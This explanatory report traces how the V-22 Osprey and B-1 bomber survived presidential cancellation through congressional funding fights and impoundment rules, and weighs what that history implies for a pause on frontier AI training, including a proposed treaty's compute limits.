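# Why Weapons Programs Survive Cancellation, and What That Means for Pausing Frontier AI

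## How weapons programs are funded and what an AI pause would stop

Congress funds American weapons programs one year at a time. A president or secretary of defense can order a program ended, but the order holds only if Congress also stops funding it. Several programs have survived such orders, including the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane; the B-1 bomber; and the F/A-XX, a planned fighter for the Navy's carriers. Other programs with similar backing ended permanently.

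Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the work of building their successors. A pause would be a deliberate, possibly temporary stop to training more capable models. Like a large aircraft program, frontier AI has suppliers, financiers, supporters in Congress and military users, all with some reason to keep the work going. Whether they could obstruct a pause the way their counterparts have protected aircraft programs depends on how weapons programs are funded and what a pause would stop.

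### A weapon's budget year

Suppose the Navy wants to keep developing a patrol aircraft in fiscal year 2028, which begins on October 1, 2027. Work on a year's budget typically starts more than two years ahead, according to the *Defense Primer* (2024) on the Pentagon's planning system by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. As the aircraft's service sponsor, the branch that wants the weapon and argues for it, the Navy writes the aircraft into a five-year spending plan. If the admirals prefer to spend the money on ships, they can drop the aircraft at this stage with little publicity.

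A Pentagon cost-assessment office then leads a review of every service's plan, and the secretary of defense may order changes. The comptroller next reviews the plan's first year as a budget request, and the secretary may order changes again. The secretary therefore has two chances to cut the aircraft before Congress votes on it. The request typically goes in December to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, and the president usually sends a full budget to Congress in February. The president can drop the aircraft even if the Navy and the secretary both want it. But the president's budget is only a request, and when an administration announces that it has canceled a weapon, it has often just left the weapon's funding out of that request.

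Congress then acts in two steps, starting with authorization. The armed services committees of the House and Senate write the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, which sets up or continues programs and lists authorized amounts in funding tables. The act provides no money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act explains. The committees can enter a zero for the aircraft, or a larger figure than the president requested. They can also put instructions in the report that accompanies the bill. These do not legally bind the Pentagon, but officials generally treat them as orders. An earlier *Defense Primer* (2021) from the same service describes authorization as a fairly reliable sign of how Congress views the funding to follow.

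The second step, appropriation, provides the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations describes many points at which the bill can be changed or blocked. A defense subcommittee in each chamber drafts the bill, the full committee may amend it, and the whole chamber votes. Each subcommittee works under a spending ceiling, and the rules block floor amendments that would breach it. A legislator who wants to rescue the aircraft on the floor may therefore have to take the money from something else, while a subcommittee member can make room for it during drafting. In the Senate, reaching a final vote may require the support of 60 of the 100 senators. Negotiators, typically from the two defense subcommittees, settle the differences between the chambers, usually in a conference report, which neither chamber can amend. The president may veto the bill, but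 only as a whole. Because Congress now frequently combines several appropriations bills into one, a veto meant to stop one aircraft could also reject the funding for much else.

If Congress has not finished its spending bills by October 1, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that lets programs keep spending at a set rate, such as the previous year's. Under a stopgap, a program that had money last year generally continues unless someone wins a vote or issues an order to stop it.

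Once the Navy has the money, it can sign or extend a contract with a prime contractor, whose subcontractors supply parts and services. The Navy can still end the work, but it then owes termination costs, such as penalties and settlements. Those costs are a real reason to hesitate, unlike sunk costs, which are already spent and can't be recovered whatever the Navy decides.

### When a president withholds the money

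A president who loses a funding fight in Congress can still decline to spend the money, which budget lawyers call impoundment. Presidents long treated appropriations as maximums, and most impoundments caused no dispute, but some did. In 1949 Congress funded aircraft for 58 Air Force groups instead of the 48 Harry Truman had requested, and Truman withheld the difference, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) recounts. Richard Nixon went much further, claiming authority to withhold money from programs simply because he opposed them. Estimates of the sums ranged from $10 billion to $18 billion, roughly 5 to 10 percent of federal spending in fiscal 1971. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, and the Senate approved the final text 75 to 0.

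The rule, now in the U.S. Code, separates canceling money from delaying it. To cancel money, the president must send Congress a special message proposing a rescission. The administration may then withhold the money for 45 days, counting only days when Congress is in continuous session. If Congress does not pass a bill canceling the money in that time, the president must release it and may not propose the same rescission again. A delay, or deferral, is lawful only to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings through changed requirements or greater efficiency, or where a statute specifically allows it. It may not run past the end of the fiscal year. A secretary's opinion that a weapon is a bad buy is not one of these grounds, which mattered in the fight over withheld Osprey money.

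The procedure favors the program because opponents must get a bill through both chambers before a deadline, while supporters only have to prevent that. In 2018 the House passed a rescission bill, but a motion to bring it to the Senate floor failed, 48 to 50. The Rescissions Act of 2025, which began with Donald Trump's request to cancel $9.4 billion, became law. Before then, no president since 1992 had used the 1974 procedure to get such a bill passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

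The rule has a contested workaround, the "pocket rescission," in which the president sends the message so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. Trump used one in 2025 against $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court declined to block it. He tried again with more than $800 million in domestic spending on September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, according to the Associated Press (Freking 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews such messages for Congress, replied within days, and its *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concludes that a president may not withhold money past its expiration date. OMB had argued in 2018 that the act sets no limit on how late a proposal may come.

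If OMB's reading prevails, expiring money will lapse when Congress does not act, instead of being released. The Supreme Court's 2025 order gave heavy weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, so the Court might not rule the same way on a domestic aircraft contract.

### What can keep a program alive

The best-known explanation for why weapons programs survive is that their suppliers are spread across many states and districts, which gives many legislators a reason to protect them. Placing contracts for this purpose is called political engineering, and whether it wins votes is an empirical question. Legislators who act together to keep a program alive form a congressional coalition, even if their reasons differ. One may want factory jobs while another wants the aircraft for the Marines.

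The military service sponsoring a weapon may still want it after the secretary of defense has rejected it, and legislators can then cite military judgment in its favor. Supporters can also argue that cancellation would waste the money already spent. This sunk-cost reasoning is poor, since the money is gone either way, but it sways people, and psychologists have run experiments on how strongly.

Reduced funding can make it possible to restart a project later. The minimum sustaining rate is the lowest level of work that keeps a production line or team intact. A coalition too weak to win full production may still secure enough money in a congressional conference committee to keep the engineers together until a more supportive administration takes office. Supporters also use the "rival argument", that stopping would let an adversary get ahead.

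### What a pause would stop

Canceling a weapon has a fairly clear meaning: the funding and the contract end. A pause of frontier AI has no settled meaning. Private companies pay for most of the training, so Congress could not end it by voting down a yearly budget. A pause could also treat training, which builds a model, differently from inference, which runs a finished model for users.

The smallest AI pause would be one company holding back its next training run. This requires no law, but it wouldn't bind competitors. A government could instead set a national limit for every developer under its jurisdiction, or several governments could make an international agreement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish a short-term pause of months to years from a long-term moratorium that might last decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,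 a nonprofit that regards a global halt as the safest course. They argue that a halt in the United States alone might be the easiest to start and would show other countries that the US government takes the danger seriously, but they doubt it would last, because other countries would eventually advance their own AI.

How long a pause could last depends on the American lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They guess that a pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, could last perhaps a couple of years. These are rough figures from late 2025, by people who already favored a global agreement.

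The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has also proposed a full draft treaty, which shows how specific a pause has to be. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Training covered by the draft | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
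| Permitted training above 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, then monitoring |
| Any training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the level at which the ban starts. To enforce the thresholds, the draft requires owners to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about two years, so a small hidden cluster could exceed the first, but banned training runs would be impractically slow.

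Under the proposed treaty, data centers may keep running existing models under monitoring, and large ones can stay where they are, in private hands. Chip factories may keep producing under supervision, though the treaty's governing council could cap yearly output. Chipmakers and data-center operators would keep much of their business, so they would have less reason to oppose the treaty than a shutdown. The companies and researchers building the next model would be hit hardest. If the US government had to take chips from private owners, Scher and colleagues suggest that it might use eminent domain and pay compensation, which would be a form of termination cost for an AI pause.

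The draft exempts inference but concedes that controls would have to cover it if an existing model could cause catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research. Barnett and Scher already include the deployment of dangerous systems in their global halt. A compute limit also becomes less restrictive over time. On the trend that the draft cites, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so after one year a training run at the legal limit could match DeepSeek-V3. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well, which is probably its hardest provision to police. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and proposes building up to it in stages.

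### Remembered survivors and forgotten cancellations

The Osprey and the B-1 are well known partly because they survived. A program that Congress ends in its third year leaves no squadrons and few books about it, so a study of famous weapons will mostly cover survivors. Such a study exaggerates how often programs survive and makes it harder to tell why they do. For example, having suppliers in forty states would not explain why some aircraft programs survived if the canceled ones had suppliers in forty states too. Explanations of survival need to be tested against programs that had the same advantages and were canceled anyway.

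It is not rare for governments to abandon technologies that once looked strategically valuable. They have undertaken or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt at a treaty ban had failed. Governments also stopped work on nuclear-powered aircraft because of the risk and cost. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped a ten-year AI effort to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more applied computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions.

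A list of abandoned technologies also has a selection problem, because whoever compiles it looks for abandonment. It shows that states can stop, but not how likely they are to. Their motives are also hard to recover. People tend to assume afterward that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when treaty commitments or bureaucratic infighting may have decided the matter. And some past restraint was easier than a pause of frontier AI would be, because a single institution controlled the work or the project had nothing to sell until the end of a long development. By contrast, several competing companies build frontier AI, and they sell each model while they train the next.

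## The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey is a tiltrotor, an aircraft with a large rotor at each wingtip. The rotors point up for takeoff and landing and swing forward in flight to work as propellers. The Marine Corps version carries 24 troops at about 290 miles an hour. Bell Helicopter in Fort Worth, Texas, and Boeing's helicopter division in Philadelphia build it together.

The Marines had been looking for a new medium transport helicopter since 1968. In 1981, Navy Secretary John Lehman saw Bell's experimental tiltrotor fly at the Paris Air Show and offered to help them develop it. *To Clip an Osprey's Wings* (1991) recounts that the Marines' aviation chief thought the technology too risky and that Lehman had to talk the Corps into it. Jensen, a Marine colonel, wrote the case study at the National War College, a Pentagon school for senior officers.

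The program began that December with all four services taking part and the Army in the lead. The Army had planned to buy 231 aircraft, but it stopped contributing in fiscal 1985, apparently to protect its own $42 billion helicopter program. In 1986 Bell and Boeing won a development contract worth just over $1.7 billion. By then the Marines were the aircraft's most forceful advocates. The first prototype flew on March 19, 1989. At the time, the Pentagon planned to buy 657 Ospreys, 552 of them for the Marines.

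### Cheney leaves it out of the budget

Two days before that flight, the Senate confirmed Dick Cheney as secretary of defense. President George H. W. Bush wanted him to cut the budget. In April, Cheney's revision removed the money for the Osprey that the Reagan administration had included in its January version. He told the House Armed Services Committee that he could not justify the cost of moving into production for "a very narrow mission" that helicopters could perform, as Bolkcom (2004) noted in *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft*, a Congressional Research Service report. Cheney was looking for programs that had not yet entered production, because stopping them early would save the most. David Chu, who ran the Pentagon's program analysis office, had opposed the Osprey for years but had failed to persuade three earlier secretaries.

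Congress compromised that fall. The House wanted to require production money for fiscal 1990, while the Senate wanted to bar the Pentagon from spending even the production money left from earlier years. Negotiators provided $255 million for development and nothing for production, and they put off the production decision until an independent study was ready. They expected the Pentagon to keep spending its fiscal 1989 money for "advance procurement", the early purchase of parts that take a long time to make, so that production could still start in 1991.

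The Pentagon read the compromise differently. In December 1989 Deputy Secretary Donald Atwood ordered the Navy to stop spending on production, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Is Told to Stop Work on Plane Congress Wants*. A senior official told the newspaper that if Congress had wanted production, it would have provided money for it. The argument had some merit, but it did not account for the fiscal 1989 money, about $334 million. The Pentagon used $133.9 million of that for termination costs and other liabilities and held on to the remaining $200 million.

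On February 6, 1990, Bush notified Congress that he was deferring the $200 million. He explained that if work resumed, the contractors would buy parts that no other aircraft could use. He called the deferral "a contingency against incurring additional unnecessary sunk costs" in a passage that GAO (1990) reprinted in its ruling. The Bush administration was citing sunk costs as a reason to stop a weapon, which supporters usually cite as a reason to continue. Its argument was sounder than the usual one because the government had not yet spent the $200 million and could still save it.

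The administration probably chose the word "contingency" because providing for contingencies is one of the three lawful grounds for a deferral. GAO rejected the claim on March 6. It ruled that Congress had decided to continue advance procurement, and that the president could not replace that policy with his own by calling the delay a contingency. But the Pentagon was still holding the money a year later.

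### Three years of withheld money

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center that works for the Pentagon, did the independent study. Its analysts compared an Osprey fleet with fleets of other aircraft. They based their conclusions mainly on cost-effectiveness over 20 years and also examined the difference in near-term costs, according to *History of Cost and Operational Effectiveness Analyses of the V-22 Osprey* (Stanzione, 2025). Stanzione was the institute's technical expert on the aircraft for the study.

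On December 15, 1989, before the study was finished, Chu's office predicted in a memo that the results would not change Cheney's decision, because affordability and priority would probably prevail again. The institute delivered the study in five classified volumes in April 1990. According to Jensen, the study found the Osprey the most cost-effective and survivable choice for every mission it examined. At a Senate hearing in July, Chu answered that the aircraft was still unaffordable. The two positions were compatible, since a fleet can be the best value over 20 years and still cost too much in the next five. But the study undercut Cheney's original claim that helicopters could do the job for less, and it won the Osprey new supporters in Congress.

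Congress and the Pentagon then repeated their dispute with larger sums each year.

| Fiscal year | Money from Congress | Response of the administration |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | About $334 million for advance procurement | Used $133.9 million for termination and other liabilities; withheld $200 million |
| 1990 | $255 million for development, none for production | Ordered production work to stop |
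| 1991 | $165 million for advance procurement, $238 million for development | Withheld the $165 million |
| 1992 | Almost $800 million for development and new prototypes, apparently including the earlier $165 million | Withheld $790 million until August 3, 1992 |

For fiscal 1991, Congress reserved the $165 million for "production representative" aircraft, which are close enough to the final design for realistic testing. It ordered the Pentagon to spend the older $200 million the same way and barred it from spending the Osprey's development money on an alternative helicopter. The negotiators added that they were not committing Congress to build the aircraft.

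Cheney was by now willing to continue development, though not production. The Pentagon asked Congress to move the $165 million into the development account and withheld it in the meantime. OMB argued that no impoundment had occurred, because it had made the money available to the Pentagon. GAO (1991) disagreed, ruling on May 7, 1991 that the Pentagon's withholding was an unauthorized deferral. An agency may lawfully fall behind in spending money if it is trying to spend it and runs into unavoidable trouble. The Osprey did have problems with vibration, weight and software, but GAO found that they had not caused the delay. It cited the Pentagon's comptroller, Sean O'Keefe, who had told a House hearing in April that Cheney had "no intention of proceeding with production".

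Bush also proposed canceling the older $200 million. Congress responded with a law that gave the Pentagon 60 days to commit the money to the Osprey. The law also removed the money's expiration date, so the Pentagon could no longer avoid spending it by letting it expire.

GAO's rulings concerned the law and did not endorse the aircraft. In September 1991, GAO's *1992 Navy Budget* (1991) advised that Congress could forgo a planned $625 million for the Osprey. Congress instead provided almost $200 million more than Bell and Boeing had said they needed. That December, the Pentagon decided to fund the reopening of the production line for the CH-46, the Marines' existing transport helicopter. The line had been closed for 20 years.

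The Pentagon withheld the new money too. It said that it could not meet the conditions Congress had attached and that the funds would be unavailable until Congress changed those conditions. GAO's *Impoundment Control* (1992), a letter of June 3, concluded that the Pentagon still had to make its best effort. GAO also inferred from the Pentagon's position that the department would hold the $790 million until the money expired. That would have canceled the funding without a vote, so GAO classified the withholding as a rescission that the president had failed to report.

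The classification gave GAO's letter more force than its earlier rulings. Under the Impoundment Control Act, such a letter counts as a rescission proposal from the president and starts the 45-day period, so the Osprey's supporters no longer had to pass anything to get the money released. On July 20, a prototype crashed while landing at Quantico, Virginia, killing seven people. Congress still passed no bill to cancel the money. The Pentagon released all of it to the Navy on August 3, when the 45 days ran out, as GAO (1992) confirmed.

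On October 22, 1992, twelve days before the presidential election, the Navy awarded Bell and Boeing a $550 million contract to build four new aircraft and modify two prototypes. Vice President Dan Quayle announced it. The original development contract ended the same month, after six years and $2 billion, with the aircraft more than 3,500 pounds over its specified weight, according to GAO's *Navy Aviation*. Cheney had delayed the Osprey by several years, and Congress had saved it from cancellation before its design was finished.

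### Why Cheney lost

The usual explanation is the supplier network. *The V-22 Controversy* (Tracy, 1992), another National War College paper by a Marine officer, reports that Bell and Boeing had dozens of subcontractors in 47 states. The passage with that figure cites an interview with Boeing's congressional affairs manager, who had an interest in a high count. A year earlier, Jensen had reported almost 40 states and about 35,000 jobs. In 2001, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cutbacks, Cancellation Possible for Osprey* that about 15,000 people in 43 states worked on the program. A count of states also gives a small parts maker the same weight as the main plants in Texas and Pennsylvania, which is one reason political scientists study roll-call votes instead.

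The suppliers were in place before April 1989, but no organized coalition had formed. A member of Representative Curt Weldon's staff told Tracy that support in Congress was broad but latent. The cancellation gave supporters a reason to organize. Weldon was a Pennsylvania Republican, and part of the aircraft would be built in his district. He assembled a group that ranged from Ron Dellums and Barney Frank on the left to Bob Dornan on the right. It also included John Murtha, the Democrat who chaired the House defense appropriations subcommittee, which drafted the spending bill.

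Bell and Boeing lobbied alongside them. They recruited former Marines across the country who were now business leaders or otherwise prominent, and these veterans repeatedly told Congress that the Osprey was good for the nation. Auto workers' unions joined what became the Tilt Rotor Technology Coalition.

Supporters also promised a civilian tiltrotor. In 1988 the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA concluded that tiltrotors could relieve crowded airports by carrying short-distance passengers to landing sites in cities. Bell and Boeing estimated that they were five years ahead of competitors in Japan and Europe. Supporters made a commercial version of the rival argument, warning that foreign companies would take over the technology if the United States dropped it. Cheney replied that if the civilian market was real, private companies could develop the aircraft themselves. His answer was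 reasonable, but the promise of a civilian aircraft gave legislators with no interest in amphibious landings a reason to vote for funding.

The Marines made the military case for the Osprey. Their commandant, General Alfred Gray, formally supported the president's budget, which left the aircraft out, but when members of Congress asked his opinion at hearings, he told them it was the only acceptable replacement for the CH-46. His successor, General Carl Mundy, also strongly supported the Osprey. The Pentagon never disputed that the Marines needed to replace the old helicopters, so Weldon could argue that Congress was choosing between two aircraft, and that any alternative would be "somebody's pork project" too.

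Tracy wrote that without the Marines' support, the program might have looked like pork and would probably have failed. He was a Marine, and he interviewed Boeing's lobbyist and aides to the Osprey's supporters in Congress, so his sources were hardly neutral. But an internal Pentagon memo from August 1990 supports his view. In it, the department's legislative affairs office proposed telling Congress that the Osprey had a low defense priority and a high constituent priority, which amounted to calling it pork. Testimony from the commandant could answer that charge, but it is hard to see how jobs in Pennsylvania could have done so.

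Service support was not always enough to save a program. Cheney also canceled the A-12, a Navy attack aircraft, and that decision held. Tracy himself gave Congress most of the credit for saving the Osprey. The coalition also had the fairly modest task in these years of winning money for development and a few prototypes. The negotiators could vote for that while still doubting the country could afford the full fleet.

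The 1992 election probably mattered only at the end. Bill Clinton and Al Gore supported the Osprey, and the Bush administration opposed it until late October, according to Bolkcom. The Pentagon released the money in August on the day the law required, so the campaign does not explain that decision. The October contract is easier to connect with the election because of its date and Quayle's role in announcing it.

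Tracy also offered a theory that he labeled speculation. Cheney, a former congressman, may have canceled the Osprey as a decoy, so that Congress would fight over it and leave his favored strategic weapons alone. Congress did fund about 95 percent of what Cheney requested for fiscal 1990, but Tracy noted that this was roughly the normal share, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

### The crashes of 2000

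The program continued under Clinton, and the Navy bought the first five production aircraft in fiscal 1997. By late 2000 the Pentagon was about to decide on full production, which would have meant 28 aircraft a year, fewer than the 36 the Marines wanted.

Two crashes stopped that decision. On April 8, 2000, an Osprey crashed near Tucson, Arizona, during an evacuation exercise, killing all 19 Marines aboard. The pilot had been descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute, though the recommended rate was 800. Investigators concluded that the aircraft had entered a vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. On December 11, another Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing four Marines. A hydraulic line had burst, and when the pilots tried to compensate, a software fault made the aircraft speed up and slow down violently.

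The Pentagon's chief weapons tester had reported in November that the Osprey could perform its missions but was too unreliable and hard to maintain. In December an anonymous letter to the press accused an Osprey squadron's commander of ordering his mechanics to falsify maintenance records. He later admitted falsifying them, and the Marine Corps removed him from command.

The Osprey was politically weaker than it had been in 1989. Cheney was now vice president, and O'Keefe was deputy director of OMB. Weldon had just lost the chairmanship of a key House subcommittee. The Los Angeles Times reported in March 2001 that some legislators privately admitted the deaths of 23 Marines made it hard to support the aircraft openly. Even the program's defenders regarded cancellation as a real possibility. The Marines again refused to consider a substitute. When a report claimed that they were looking for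 one, their commandant, General James Jones, denied in a statement that the Corps was developing any backup plan.

William Cohen, Clinton's last defense secretary, had appointed a four-member panel, chaired by a retired Marine general, to review the program. In April 2001 the panel reported that the Osprey was not ready for operational use because of problems with safety, training and reliability, but it found nothing inherently wrong with tiltrotor technology. It recommended cutting production to the "bare minimum" while engineers fixed the aircraft and pilots tested it again.

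### Eleven aircraft a year

The V-22 was to be built at the minimum sustaining rate, which program officials first estimated at 12 aircraft a year, less than half the number once planned for fiscal 2002. Congress settled on 11. Jones and the Pentagon's comptroller both said the aim was to keep the subcontractors in business while the program dealt with its problems. A small supplier that loses its orders may lay off its workers or leave the defense business, and to speed up production later, the program has to find and train a replacement.

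Congress also wrote the arrangement into law, requiring production to stay at the minimum until the secretary of defense certified that the Osprey was safe, reliable, maintainable and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft Program* (2012). The Pentagon bought about 11 aircraft a year from fiscal 2002 through fiscal 2006, although the report's table of purchases lists 9 for fiscal 2002.

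The low production rate gave each side something it wanted. Skeptics got a slowdown, two years of new flight tests and a study of alternative helicopters, while supporters kept the production line and the suppliers. Neither side had to win a vote on whether the Osprey should exist, and while the tests went on, the default was to build another 11 aircraft.

In line with the panel's advice, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut $475 million from procurement for fiscal 2001 and add $80 million for redesign and testing. Engineers rerouted the hydraulic lines and improved the warning system, and test flights resumed in May 2002. The Navy also relaxed some requirements. For example, the Osprey no longer had to be able to land like a helicopter after losing engine power, or to protect its crew from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Critics complained that the Navy was lowering the standard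 to fit the aircraft.

Buying slowly made each Osprey more expensive, and the Navy planned to put 19 finished aircraft into storage and modify them later. The Pentagon also kept adding to the fleet before it knew whether the aircraft worked, buying 42 in fiscal years 2002 through 2005. Those purchases were sunk costs by the time a Pentagon board approved full production in September 2005, but an existing fleet with trained crews is also a practical reason to continue.

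The slowdown nevertheless constrained production. In August 2003 the Marines wanted to raise production to 20 aircraft in fiscal 2006, but Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, refused because of the risk. Purchases in fiscal 2006 stayed at 11. The suppliers were still there when the tests ended, and production grew quickly. The Pentagon bought 24 Ospreys in fiscal 2008 and 36 in fiscal 2009, under a five-year contract worth $10.4 billion.

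### The Osprey in 2026

The Marine Corps received its 359th and last Osprey on July 28, 2026, 37 years after Cheney tried to end the program. According to a Marine Corps statement in Seapower's *U.S. Marine Corps receives final MV-22B Osprey, completing program of record* (2026), Marine Ospreys had by then flown more than 686,500 hours since entering service in 2007, and they provided 75 percent of the Corps' rotary-wing assault transport. The Air Force and Navy fly smaller fleets. Bloomberg Law's *V-22 Osprey Accidents Rose In Last Two Years, Watchdog Says* (2025) put the cost of the whole program at $56 billion.

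The Osprey's safety record remains in dispute. Four fatal accidents between 2022 and late 2025 killed 20 service members, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). The worst was in November 2023, when an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan with eight people aboard. The services then grounded every Osprey for more than three months.

GAO measured serious accidents, meaning those that caused a death, a permanent disability, extensive hospitalization, at least $600,000 in damage or the loss of an aircraft. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, presented the rates to two House subcommittees:

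| Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Fiscal 2015–2022 | Fiscal 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps Osprey | 8.58 | 13.93 |
| Air Force Osprey | 50.58 | 88.74 |

The Navy's Ospreys, which entered service in 2021, had no serious accidents through fiscal 2024. A few accidents can sharply raise a small fleet's rate, and the Marine and Air Force increases are based on a combined 18 accidents. But the Air Force version had the highest accident rate among 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of the nine years GAO analyzed. The Marine version was among the ten worst of 21 Navy and Marine types in nine of ten years.

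The aircraft's defenders use a different measure. SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), a commentary critical of GAO, cites a ten-year rate of about 3.4 mishaps per 100,000 hours for the Marine version, which ranks near the middle among the Corps' aircraft. It also objects to GAO's grouping of the worst accidents with less severe ones. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since an aircraft among the ten worst of 21 types can also rank near the middle. The commentary's figure does not cover the Air Force version, though the Air Force's special operations command told Defense One (2025) that it had "complete confidence in the aircraft".

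GAO attributed 138 of 242 reported causes of serious accidents to human error in operating the aircraft, and 73 to failures of parts or systems. It most strongly criticized the program's slow response to known dangers. Excluding general hazards such as bird strikes, 28 safety risks were unresolved in June 2025, and half of them had been open for about nine years or longer. The Navy's own review, released at the same time, found that managers had often identified risks without working to eliminate them, according to The Air Current. For example, before the crash off Japan, the program office had assessed the risks of the gearboxes that drive the rotors but had not passed the findings on to the units flying the aircraft.

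The Pentagon accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, and all five were still open in July 2026. The Marine Corps plans to fly the Osprey until 2055. It expects improved gearboxes to be in place throughout its fleet by January 2033, according to Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades*.

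## The B-1 bomber

Congress saved the Osprey by funding it each year that the administration tried to end it, but the B-1 was revived after Congress had accepted its cancellation. President Jimmy Carter ended production on June 30, 1977, Congress eventually agreed, and contractors laid off thousands of workers. In October 1981 President Ronald Reagan announced that the Air Force would buy 100 of the bombers.

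The B-1 is a long-range bomber whose wings sweep back for high speed. The Air Force planned to fly it into the Soviet Union at low altitude, where radar has trouble telling an aircraft from the ground below. It was meant to succeed the B-52, a 1950s bomber. The Air Force had been trying to replace the B-52 since 1954, according to the RAND report *Case Study of Risk Management in the USAF B-1B Bomber Program* (Bodilly, 1993). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had canceled an earlier candidate, the B-70, in 1963. Rockwell won the B-1 contract in 1970, and the first prototype flew in December 1974. The Air Force wanted 244 of the bombers.

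### Carter ends production

By 1977 the price of one B-1 had risen from an estimated $30 million to $100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *B-1A*. The cheaper alternative was the cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that a B-52 could launch from outside Soviet defenses. Two former Air Force pilots argued for it in a 1976 study for the Brookings Institution, and the Air Force responded with a 32-page critique, according to Hodgson's Army War College monograph *Deciding to Buy* (2010).

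In 1975 Air Force officers and Rockwell officials ran a joint lobbying campaign for the B-1 from the Pentagon, according to the journalist Nick Kotz in *The Chesapeake Bay goose hunt, the beautiful secretary*. They kept tally sheets on all 535 members of Congress and matched each one with a suitable lobbyist. For example, they assigned Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee to the lobbyist for Avco, which hoped to build the wings in Nashville.

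Opponents could not kill the B-1 in 1976, but they postponed the decision. The spending law for fiscal 1977 limited B-1 procurement to $87 million a month until February 1, 1977, after the next inauguration. Congress provided $1.53 billion for the bomber that fiscal year, according to the Department of Defense's *Statement by the Secretary of Defense*, which announced the first production contracts. Carter, who had called the B-1 wasteful during his campaign, reviewed it after taking office. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the B-1 could penetrate Soviet defenses for only 5 to 10 years longer than the B-52. Defense Secretary Harold Brown recommended cancellation on June 24.

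The Pentagon issued stop-work orders on June 30 and terminated the production contracts on July 6. Carter did not ask Congress to cancel the $462 million in leftover procurement money until July 19. GAO (1977) found this order of events legal because Congress had provided the money as part of a lump sum for Air Force aircraft and no statute required buying B-1s. The committee reports that mentioned the bombers were not binding. In a letter to the budget director four days later, GAO warned that dismantling a program before Congress voted could present lawmakers with a fait accompli.

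Congress took seven months to settle the matter. Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, lists the main votes:

| Date | Roll call | Proposal | Yes–no |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18, 1977 | Senate vote 297 | Remove B-1 production money from the fiscal 1978 bill | 59–36 |
| July 19, 1977 | Senate vote 306 | Cut $200 million from continued B-1 research | 27–71 |
| September 8, 1977 | House vote 484 | Accept the Senate's removal of production money | 202–199 |
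| December 6, 1977 | House vote 692 | Cancel the $462 million from fiscal 1977 | 166–191 |
| February 1, 1978 | Senate vote 662 | Insist on canceling the $462 million | 58–37 |
| February 22, 1978 | House vote 764 | Cancel the $462 million | 234–182 |

The 45-day limit on Carter's request ran out, and the administration had to release the $462 million on October 5. The same rule later preserved the Osprey's funding. But B-1 production had already stopped. GAO (1977) reported on October 12 that contractors had laid off more than 8,000 people and that stopping and restarting production would waste about $100 million. The Pentagon thought Rockwell would need 60 days to resume production work, and Rockwell expected to need 90 days to bring its subcontractors back. Rockwell now wanted up to $680 million for two bombers, roughly what it had once estimated for three. These costs probably made it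 easier for the House to give in the following February.

### Test flights and studies

Carter's order ended production but let research continue. At least 30 of the senators who voted on July 18 to remove the production money voted the next day to protect the research money. Congress gave the research program more than $400 million after the cancellation, according to Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber*. Gordon Adams, who wrote the article, had lobbied against the bomber in 1977.

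Rockwell had built three prototypes and nearly finished a fourth when Carter canceled production. Congress paid to complete the fourth and to keep all four flying. The tests ran through 1981 and totaled more than 2,000 hours, which was enough to prove the airframe and the engines. The defensive electronics, meant to jam Soviet radar, were still unfinished at the cancellation and were never fully tested on the prototypes.

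The administration had its own reasons to continue the flights. Time's *Carter's Big Decision* reported that they would help engineers refine the jamming equipment for future bombers and would leave Carter free to change his mind. He had said at his press conference that he might do so if relations with the Soviet Union deteriorated.

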